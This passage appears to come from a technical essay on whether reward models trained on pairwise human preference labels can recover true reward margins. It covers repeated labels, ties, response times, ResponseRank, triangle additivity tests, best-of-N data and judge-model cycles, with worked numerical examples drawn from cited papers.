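where the expectation is over pairs. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of $p$ up to $p^k$. The counts therefore depend on the distribution of $p$ only through its first $k$ moments, $\mathbb{E}[p], \mathbb{E}[p^2], \ldots, \mathbb{E}[p^k]$. If two distributions share these moments, no number of pairs can distinguish them.

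Statisticians know this problem from testing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces it to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to infer how ability varies among people who had each answered only a few questions. Here a pair of responses corresponds to a person, and a label to an answer.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give a simple estimate of each moment. For $n$ pairs and any $j \le k$,

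$$\widehat{\mathbb{E}[p^j]} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \binom{X_i}{j}\Big/\binom{k}{j}.$$

Each term is the fraction of size-$j$ subsets of the pair's labels in which every label favours the first response. If three of four labels favour the first response, the pair contributes $3/6 = 0.5$ to the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$.

Random ordering also makes the distribution of $p$ symmetric around 1/2. Writing $d = p - 1/2$, the chances that all the labels on a pair agree are

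$$\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2], \qquad \tfrac14 + 3\,\mathbb{E}[d^2], \qquad \tfrac18 + 3\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^4]$$

for two, three and four labels. A third label makes the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ more precise but reveals nothing new about the spread. The fourth label brings in $\mathbb{E}[d^4]$.

### Two worlds with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical uniform world, labellers prefer the better response 75% of the time in every pair, so every margin is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. In a mixed world, labellers always choose the same response in a quarter of the pairs, where the margin is infinite, and choose at random in the rest, where the margin is zero.

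| Outcome | Uniform world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three labels agree | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Four labels agree | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Four labels split 3–1 | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| Four labels split 2–2 | 21.1% | 28.1% |

With two or three labels per pair, the worlds are indistinguishable. With four, the share of unanimous pairs differs by only 2.3 percentage points, and it takes about 1,600 pairs for that gap to reach two standard errors. The share of 3–1 splits differs by 9.4 points, which about 110 pairs are enough to show. Developers with four labels per pair can therefore learn much more from the whole table of splits than from the rate of unanimity alone.

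This comparison is unusually favourable because the two worlds are opposite extremes. Among all datasets with 62.5% agreement between two labels, the uniform world has the lowest possible share of unanimous sets of four labels and the mixed world has the highest. Between these extremes, datasets with different margins can have the same share. For example, half the pairs in one dataset could be ties and the other half have margins of 1.76, while in another dataset 10% of pairs could be certain and the other 90% have margins of 0.87. Both datasets have 62.5% agreement between two labels and 32.8% unanimity among four, and all their other four-label counts match too.

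The same calculation applies to InstructGPT, whose labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the labels were independent, that rate would fit either a margin of about 1.6 on every pair or a dataset in which 45% of pairs are certain and 55% are ties.

### Estimating the spread

With few labels per pair, a histogram of the pairs' vote shares exaggerates the true spread. In the uniform world, four labels are unanimous for 32% of pairs, so the histogram would make many pairs look certain when none are.

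Tian and colleagues instead place a fine grid of values of $p$ between 0 and 1, then find the weights on the grid whose moments best match the estimated ones. Vinayak and colleagues choose a distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. They point out that the best-fitting expected counts are unique, but many distributions can produce them. It is therefore safer to report the range of distributions that fit than to plot one of them as the answer.

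Both papers measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The histogram's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, both alternatives reduce this to order $1/k$. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) improves the error bound further, but no method can recover the missing moments. Tian and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected error of any method exceeds $1/(4k)$. The uniform and mixed worlds are 0.25 apart, so with three labels per pair any method must have an expected error of at least 0.125 in one of them.

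Margins are harder to estimate than $p$ itself, because a small error in $p$ produces a large error in the margin when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A few labels per pair can show that many margins are large, but not how large.

The agreement rate does limit how accurate a reward model can be. The best possible model always predicts the response that most people prefer. Its accuracy against single labels is 75% in the uniform world but only 62.5% in the mixed world. In general, if two labels agree at rate $a$, the ceiling lies between

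$$a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(a - \tfrac12\right)}.$$

For an agreement rate $a$ of 72.6%, this gives a range from 72.6% to 83.6%. A model's accuracy on fresh labels can also help distinguish the two worlds. For example, an accuracy of 70% when $a$ is 62.5% rules out the mixed world.

### Indifferent people or divided people

An even split between A and B can arise because everyone is indifferent, or because half of the people firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry margin is zero in both cases. Even a million labels from a million different people wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because each label is a single draw with probability 1/2 in either case.

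Asking the same person again can. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ prefers the first response, and suppose that a person's repeated answers are independent. Then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

Two people agree 50% of the time whether people are indifferent or evenly divided. But when asked the same question again, indifferent people repeat their first answer only 50% of the time, while divided people always repeat it. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, which would make them look more divided than they are. Waiting a long time before asking again and swapping the order of the responses would reduce this problem.

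If people's margins differ, the Bradley-Terry margin between responses A and B is the log-odds of a vote for A, not the average of the individual margins. Suppose 40% of people have a margin of 10 in favour of A and 60% have a margin of 2 in favour of B. The average margin favours A by 2.8, but A wins only 47% of the votes, so the fitted margin is −0.11 and a reward model trained on these labels would rank B above A.

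The way developers combine votes also affects the estimated margin. Fang and colleagues note that standard practice reduces split votes to a single majority label. In the uniform world, the majority of three labels favours the better response 84.4% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels would learn a margin of 1.69 instead of 1.10. Training on the share of votes avoids this inflation. But as Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley-Terry model can then represent disagreement only as a smaller margin, so it doesn't distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who have no strong preference.

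### Disagreement in three datasets

Fang and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of comparisons receive split votes in datasets including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. MultiPref is the most useful of these for the moment calculation because each of its 10,461 pairs has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) removed pairs with very long texts and found that 26.3% of the remaining individual labels are ties.

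MultiPref draws its four labels from two populations, experts and crowdworkers, which complicates the moment calculation but makes another test possible. If experts prefer the first response with probability $p_1$ and crowdworkers with probability $p_2$, agreement within the groups exceeds agreement between them by $(p_1 - p_2)^2$ on average. Developers can use this difference to detect a divide between experts and crowdworkers without having anyone label the same pair twice, but they can't use it to detect divisions within each group.

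Khorasani and colleagues give the number of comparisons in the HelpSteer datasets before and after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the 8,677 training comparisons are ties, compared with 5.6% of the 38,459 in HelpSteer3. These are ties in the combined label, which can hide split votes.

Khorasani and colleagues also checked how often individual HelpSteer3 annotators agree. They held out one annotator's vote at a time and kept it only if the remaining annotators all chose the same response. In their development sample, this gave 7,165 votes on 2,467 comparisons, and about 118 of those votes disagreed with the remaining annotators. These totals fit exactly if every comparison had three votes, because a unanimous comparison then contributes three held-out votes and a split one contributes only the dissenting vote. In that case, 4.8% of the comparisons had a split vote.

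That is surprisingly low, because if two labels agreed 72.6% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, three labels would split on 41% of pairs. HelpSteer3 may have clearer pairs or more consistent annotators, but removing outlying votes before release would also lower the figure. Developers should check whether a dataset contains all the votes before using its counts to estimate true margins.

### Stated strength

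Many datasets also record how strong each preference is, which could help most when annotators all agree. If everyone prefers A to both B and C, the votes don't show which gap is larger, but annotators might call one preference slight and the other clear.

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stated strength predicts agreement in HelpSteer3, where annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. For each held-out vote, they averaged the other annotators' ratings and compared the result with how often the held-out annotator chose the same response.

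| Average strength among the others | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The difference is similar in the training sample of 57,566 votes, at 4.2 points.

Stronger preferences therefore seem easier to reproduce. But all the votes in the table come from comparisons on which the other annotators were unanimous, so 100% doesn't mean universal agreement. A filter on outlying votes might also explain why there were no dissenting votes among the 3,929, because a vote against two strong preferences would be the most obvious outlier. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't show the steps between ratings to be equal. It also doesn't distinguish a large reward gap from an ordinary gap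 with little noise.

Even perfectly reliable ratings would give the order of the margins but not their sizes. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showing that an ordering of utility differences determines the utility up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. The theorem requires a richer set of options than most prompts have, as does identification with an unknown link function.

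### Ties

Letting labellers declare a tie helps to separate indifference from division, because indifferent people can say so and divided people have no reason to. The Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry, adds a threshold $\epsilon$ for this purpose. For a margin $m$,

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(m - \epsilon), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-m - \epsilon),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With many labels on one pair, the two win rates determine both unknowns. Half the difference between their log-odds is $m$, and half their sum is $-\epsilon$.

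A single tie is weak evidence of a zero margin. When $\epsilon = 1$, labellers declare a tie 46% of the time if the margin is 0 and 37% of the time if it is 1.10. Discarding ties, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with MultiPref, inflates the estimated margin. For the pair with a margin of 1.10, the first response beats the second by 4.8 to 1 among the remaining labels, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the margin as 1.57.

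### Response times

People often decide faster when their preference is strong. The drift-diffusion model explains this by supposing that evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A larger difference in utility makes the evidence drift faster. In the simplest version, the average decision time for a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to

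$$\frac{\tanh(m/2)}{m}.$$

A margin of 1.10 shortens decision time by only 9% compared with a tie. But raising the margin from 5 to 10 roughly halves decision time, while the win rate barely changes. In theory, response times therefore complement votes by providing information about large margins. Kaufmann and colleagues cite earlier work that reaches the same conclusion.

Real response times also include reading, and they vary with fatigue, experience and the annotator's usual speed. In MultiPref, annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, and the recorded time covers all of this. Kaufmann and colleagues found that an annotator's times correlated at 0.47 with text length but only at −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which shrank to −0.05 after grouping texts of similar length. The negative sign is as expected, but a correlation this weak gives almost no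 information about the margin of a single pair.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from such imperfect signals. The method first groups comparisons within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one annotator. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy entry with a margin of zero at the bottom. If the model's margins for the preferred responses are $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ in that order, the probability of the ranking is

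$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{m_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{m_j}}.$$

Training makes the observed rankings more probable. The dummy entry pushes every preferred response above its rival, and the order of the other entries pushes stronger preferences towards larger margins. For a group with one comparison, the ranking probability is $e^{m}/(1+e^{m}) = \sigma(m)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the ranking that puts "A over C" above "A over B" has probability 0.49, and the reverse ranking has probability 0.22.

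To test whether this recovers the sizes of reward differences, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated labellers with known utilities and response times. Each dataset had 50 training comparisons spread over five groups, each with its own random speed. They measured the correlation between true and learned absolute differences, where 0 means the model has learned nothing about their relative sizes and 1 is ideal.

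| Simulated labellers | Correlation, Bradley-Terry | Correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training reaches a correlation of about 0.5 from one label per pair. A pair's single label can't show the size of its margin, so this information must come from features that the pairs share. ResponseRank improves the correlation, but only when the comparisons are grouped correctly. Ranking all comparisons together, despite the differences in speed, lowered the correlation to between 0.33 and 0.42. Another method, which predicted response times from an assumed formula, did slightly better than ResponseRank in two of the three settings when all groups had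 the same speed, but its correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.37 when they didn't.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen preference label per pair. They tested the models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which has different prompts and responses, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
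|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 52.6% |
| ResponseRank with annotator agreement | 55.6% |
| ResponseRank with stated strength | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank with random strengths | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank with response times | 47.2% |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and the small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant ($p = 0.41$). Annotator agreement clearly helped. With it, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but computing agreement took four labels per pair, so ResponseRank used nearly three times as many labels. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agreement as a proof of concept for a strong signal. The experiment doesn't show whether spending the extra labels on new pairs would have helped more.

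A fairer comparison gives Bradley-Terry the same four votes, in the form of soft labels. This changed its RewardBench 2 score by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, depending on how the votes were combined, and neither change was significant. ResponseRank therefore benefited more from the votes than the standard loss did, but it was also sensitive to errors in them. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the strengths of half the comparisons, the version with full-sized rankings fell below Bradley-Terry, while the version with rankings of only two comparisons was much more robust.

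These results concern the relative sizes of margins. Doubling every learned margin wouldn't change the correlation in the simulations, so the correlation can't be used to tell whether a model's margins are all twice as large as they should be. The training loss doesn't rule this out either, because under Bradley-Terry the margins can grow without bound if the model ranks every comparison correctly.

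## Testing whether a single reward per response fits the labels

Repeated labels let us estimate the margin for each pair of responses separately, whether or not the margins are consistent with one another. A reward model requires them to be consistent, because it gives each response one number and computes every margin from those numbers. If no such numbers exist, there is no true reward to identify, even up to a constant. We can test whether they exist using labels on pairs that form a loop.

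### Adding log-odds around a triangle

Let $W(y,y')$ be the log-odds that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds are margins, so around any triangle of responses

$$W(A,B) + W(B,C) + W(C,A) = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

In the running example, the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1, those of preferring B to C are 1, and those of preferring A to C are 2. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

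Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Each log-odds is 0.405, and they sum to 1.216 rather than zero, so no reward fits exactly. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons. Its loss is 0.693, while a predictor that used the true probabilities would reach 0.673. A developer looking only at the loss would probably conclude that the labellers were indifferent.

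Checking triangles is enough if labellers have compared every pair of responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a reward exists exactly when $W$ sums to zero around every triangle. In that case, $r(y) = W(y, y_0)$ is a valid reward for any fixed response $y_0$, because the triangle formed by $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ gives $W(y,y') = r(y) - r(y')$.

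If some pairs are missing, loops of four or more responses can also provide independent checks. The number of independent checks is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus the number of connected parts in the comparison graph. For four responses, comparing all six pairs gives three checks, a ring of four pairs gives one, and a chain gives none.

Preferences can be transitive, meaning that they contain no cycles, and still fail this test. If A beats C only 80% of the time instead of 88.1%, the responses still have a clear order, but the sum is 0.61. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model exists exactly when preferences are transitive, but it uses a broader definition of a reward model that doesn't fix how rewards turn into probabilities. Bradley-Terry also requires the sizes of the preferences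 to add up.

### How many labels the test needs

With $n$ independent labels on each pair, the standard error of the sum is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{three pairs}} \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}.$$

The 60% cycle reaches two standard errors with about 34 labels per pair. The example with a clear order needs about 175.

Pooling triangles from many prompts reduces the number of labels each pair needs. One can divide each triangle's sum by its standard error, square the result and average over triangles. The average should be close to 1 if Bradley-Terry holds. With 20 labels per pair, it would be about 3.4 if every triangle were a 60% cycle. Looking for individual triangles whose sums are more than two standard errors from zero is less reliable, since about one in twenty will be that far away by chance.

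With only one label per pair, the rate at which three labels form a cycle mostly measures noise. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly and the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, single labels still form a cycle 12.7% of the time. The rate is 25% for coin flips and only 28% for the 60% cycle, in which each response beats the next 60% of the time.

Most preference datasets can't support the test because they have only one pair of responses per prompt, and a triangle needs three responses that are each compared with the other two. InstructGPT's rankings contain many triangles, but one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so the test would need several people to rank the same responses. A shared reward model links different prompts, but a poor fit might then come from the model's features rather than from Bradley-Terry. A developer who wants to test Bradley-Terry directly has to collect data for the purpose,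 for example three responses to each of 100 prompts, with 20 people judging each pair.

### Testing the link function

Checking additivity also tests the choice of sigmoid, because margins that add up under one link function generally don't under another. Under the normal link, the 73.1% probabilities for A over B and for B over C each become a margin of 0.616. A's margin over C should then be 1.232, but the observed 88.1% corresponds to 1.179.

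The gap of 0.053 is small. The sum of the two smaller margins implies that A beats C 89.1% of the time, one percentage point more than the actual rate. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes roughly 9,000 labels per pair. Larger differences in reward reduce that number, to about 840 for rewards of 4, 2 and 0.

Datasets with one to four labels per pair fall far short of this. Comparing the held-out loss of a sigmoid model and a normal model pools the evidence over many pairs, but the difference will usually be small and could also come from noise that varies between responses. Developers usually choose the sigmoid for convenience, and the choice rarely matters for ranking responses.

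Some patterns of labels don't fit a single reward per response under any increasing, symmetric link function. With such a link, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. The triangle in which A beats C 80% of the time satisfies this condition, so a different link could explain those labels, but no such link can explain the 60% cycle.

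### What training recovers when the model is false

When no reward fits, training returns the Bradley-Terry distribution closest to the labels in frequency-weighted KL divergence. If each response has its own free score, the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for every response, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong.

When no Bradley-Terry reward matches the preferences exactly, the best fit depends on how heavily each pair is weighted. Suppose labellers compare A with B ten times as often as each other pair in the 60% cycle. The best fit changes from a three-way tie to the ranking A, C, B, with A 0.35 above B and C halfway between them, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If a true Bradley-Terry reward existed, changing the weights would not move the best fit.

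Pukdee and colleagues tested what training recovers on a synthetic task with 16 items whose true rewards lie between −1 and 1. They created a second set of preferences by shifting probability around three-item cycles, which leaves each item's total wins unchanged. In the running example, a shift of ten percentage points gives 83.1% for A over B, 83.1% for B over C and 78.1% for A over C. The best-fitting rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, but the probabilities they predict are off by ten points on every pair.

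| Training comparisons | Reward error, Bradley-Terry labels | Reward error, altered labels | Probability error, Bradley-Terry labels | Probability error, altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error falls in both settings, and the difference in the last row is within the noise. But the probability error stays high for the altered labels, because no reward can reproduce them. The learned reward can therefore converge as data accumulate even when the model is wrong.

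### How the pairs were made

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition that depends on how developers build the dataset. Suppose that, for each prompt, they draw the preferred response from a distribution $p_+(y \mid x)$ and the rejected response independently from $p_-(y \mid x)$. The data then have exactly Bradley-Terry form, with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

plus a prompt offset. This follows from comparing the two ways a pair can appear. The data contain "A over B" in proportion to $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$ and "B over A" in proportion to $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$, so the log of their ratio is $r(A) - r(B)$. For example, if rejected responses are equally likely to be A, B or C and preferred ones have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the margins are again 1, 1 and 2.

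Conversely, any preferences that follow Bradley-Terry could have come from a dataset built this way, although the actual dataset may have been built differently.

The log-ratio implies that when developers take preferred responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model, the reward measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model. This may differ from the response's quality. If the strong model is ten times as likely to use bullet points, and the models are otherwise identical, bullet points add $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the reward.

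Many developers instead create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, for example to correct a mistake. The two responses are then strongly dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model for such data. Dependence alone doesn't rule the model out, because people who judge the edited pairs may still make choices that follow it. The risk is greater when developers assume that the edited version wins. Every edit then counts as a certain improvement, and edits with different aims can produce a cycle. One editor might shorten A into B, another might add a source to B to make C, and a third might restore the missing detail and remove the source, which gives A again.

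Pukdee and colleagues note that statistical tests for independence may be hard to apply to data as high-dimensional as text. It is easier to check the documentation to see whether anyone compared the two responses.

### Best-of-N data

Another common method generates $N$ responses to a prompt and takes the best as the preferred one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward this produces, assuming a judge who always identifies the best response. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a randomly generated response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of $N$ is $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, the log-ratio formula gives

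$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution that generates the responses. This reward always ranks responses in the same order as the true one, but its margins are different. Suppose the language model generates A, B and C equally often, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

| $N$ | Learned margin of A over B | Learned margin of B over C |
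|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 2.71 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 5.54 |

Both true margins are 1. These labels, like other noiseless labels, depend only on the order of the true rewards, so $N$ and how often the model generates each response determine the sizes of the learned margins. Best-of-N data can therefore pass the triangle test perfectly without containing any information about the size of the true reward gaps.

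In practice, developers take the rejected response from the same $N$ candidates, choosing a random one or the worst. The preferred response is then better in every pair, so Bradley-Terry fails and the margins grow without bound unless something limits them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a suitable class of bounded rewards, the best fit approaches the best fit for separately drawn responses as $N$ grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ for a random rejected response, and exponentially for the worst one.

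A larger $N$ widens the margins but leaves the comparisons less connected, since most pairs involve a top response. In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The larger $N$ used a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses.

### Cycles when language models judge

Several recent papers measure how often language models used as judges produce cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) finds cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall rate of 10.8% for the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models on questions from Quora and finds fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some cycles occur because models favour the option in a particular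 position.

These rates alone don't count against Bradley-Terry, because the running example produces cycles 12.7% of the time from single labels. They would be stronger evidence against it if the judge always repeated its answer. A count of cycles also ignores how far the preferences are from transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that if A always beats B and B always beats C, a count treats a 49% chance of A beating C the same as a 0% chance, and it proposes a graded measure instead.

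Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a stronger test, based on repeated choices, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than noise around a single ordering could explain, whatever the link function. The violations remained significant when the wording and order of presentation were held fixed.

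In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent orderings, and they fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. But in eight of the 28 model-task combinations, it put nearly all its weight on one ordering even though the choices had failed the test, so some of the violations must be small or have another cause. Multiple orderings also don't always reflect competing values. On city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

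### Pooling people who disagree

Human preferences can form a cycle in aggregate even when each person is consistent. If three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The log-odds around this cycle sum to $3\ln 2 \approx 2.08$.

Pooling labels from different people can break additivity even when nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose half the labellers are indifferent and the other half follow Bradley-Terry with rewards of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% and A to C 74%. The log-odds around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A then sum to 0.55, whereas additivity requires 0. Testing a triangle can therefore sometimes reveal a mix of labellers that can't be detected from votes on a single pair. It can't show that mixing is the cause, because a wrong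 link function can produce the same sum.

The Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a runaway car should spare, provides evidence of such mixing. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers, 59% of the weight went to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that favours law-abiding, high-status people over both groups, and 15% to a third. These components lack independent validation, and the method can't fully separate distinct orderings from noise correlated across items.

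Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how much pooling harms a reward model that scores responses through an embedding. They split the model's excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows the pooled probabilities, into two parts. The embedding loss arises when responses with different win rates have the same embedding and so must receive the same reward. The agreement cost is the loss from preferences that no single reward can fit, and it is at least a constant times a weighted average of the squared triangle sums. An embedding reveals the cycle among A, B and C if it separates A and C, but not if it merges them.

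Dong and colleagues tested synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, and found that richer embeddings reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. With exact fitting, extra detail can't by itself raise the best total loss, because a model with a finer embedding can still give two responses the same reward. The intermediate minimum therefore has to come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or embeddings that don't simply add detail.

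### Whether a projected reward is still useful

A reward that fits imperfectly may still be good enough. Wills and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for three responses compared equally often, the best reward's excess loss is at most $C^2/72$, where $C$ is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. The misfit is spread over three pairs, so each log-odds is off by about $C/3$. In the example where response A beats response C 80% of the time, the bound is 0.005 and the best fit has margins of 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64. This fit ranks every pair correctly, so the misfit doesn't affect a developer who only needs to choose the best response.

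Dong and colleagues note that earlier work shows the projected ranking, given by the best Bradley-Terry fit, orders responses by their Borda count, which is their average win rate against the alternatives. This holds when labellers compare all pairs equally often.

However, the response with the highest average win rate may not be the one that a majority prefers to every other response. If 60% of people rank the responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, a majority prefers A to both B and C. But A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether majority preference or broad acceptability matters more.

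A projection can also go badly wrong when the labels are perfect but the model is too limited. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for DPO, which works when responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The policy starts with all three equally likely, and its single parameter can raise B's probability only by lowering A's. If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, training raises B's probability to match its win rate over C. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of A, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

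The labels in this example satisfy additivity exactly, so the triangle test wouldn't detect the problem. Held-out comparisons between A and B would reveal it, because the trained policy's margins favour B while labellers prefer A 73.1% of the time. Collecting equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs raises the average reward to 1.17, but the limited policy then ranks C above B.

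## Testing recovery by refitting and comparing reward models

Even when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, training can fail to recover the reward that generated them. The compared pairs may not determine every reward difference, or the penalty, the stopping rule or the network may distort the result. A developer can test for this by training on labels simulated from a known reward and checking whether the trained model recovers it. Training several models on the real labels and comparing them tests whether the data determine the reward differences.

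### Recovering a known reward

The simulated-recovery test keeps the prompts, responses and pairs of the real dataset and replaces only the labels.

1. Choose a reward $r^*$ that scores every response. An existing reward model with a different base model will do. The model under test would make recovery too easy, because its network can certainly represent its own scores.
2. Divide $r^*$ by a constant so that two simulated labels on a pair agree about as often as two real labellers do. Without this step, a reward model with margins of around 11 would produce almost noiseless labels.
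3. Label each pair at random, with the first response winning with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))$. Draw as many labels per pair as the real dataset has.
4. Train on these labels with the usual network, penalty and stopping rule.
5. Score several responses to each held-out prompt under both rewards. Subtract each prompt's mean score, separately for each reward.
6. Plot the centred fitted scores against the centred true ones.

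Centring removes the prompt offsets, which can otherwise hide a perfect recovery. In the earlier two-prompt example, one reward gave A, B, C, D and E the scores 2, 1, 0, 3 and 0, and an equivalent reward gave them 7, 6, 5, 1 and −2. The correlation between the two lists is 0.13. After centring, both lists are 1, 0, −1, 1.5 and −1.5.

Let $u$ be the centred true scores and $v$ the centred fitted ones. The slope of the best line through the origin is $\sum uv / \sum u^2$. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, three possible fits look like this:

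| Fitted rewards | Centred | Slope | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | Recovered up to the prompt offset |
| 14, 12, 10 | 2, 0, −2 | 2 | Correct ratios, but the scale is twice too large |
| 9, 7.4, 7.6 | 1, −0.6, −0.4 | 0.7 | Scattered around the line, with B and C in the wrong order |

Hong and colleagues apply the same test to DPO's log ratios, which should fall on a straight line of slope 1 when plotted against the true reward. The true reward belongs on the horizontal axis because, if we swap the axes, estimation noise flattens the fitted line even when the fit is right on average.

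The points can also follow a rising curve, in which case training recovered the order of the responses but not the sizes of the gaps. Such a model fails the slope test but can still do well at picking the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues argue that recovering the order is enough for this purpose, because any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the same response ranked highest. Their experiments cover more than 12,000 training runs, with six base models, six levels of label noise and five random seeds.

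### Telling missing comparisons from too few labels

Scatter around the line can mean that the pairs don't determine some reward differences, or that there are too few labels to estimate them well. Because the labels are simulated, we can draw more of them for the same pairs and see whether the scatter shrinks.

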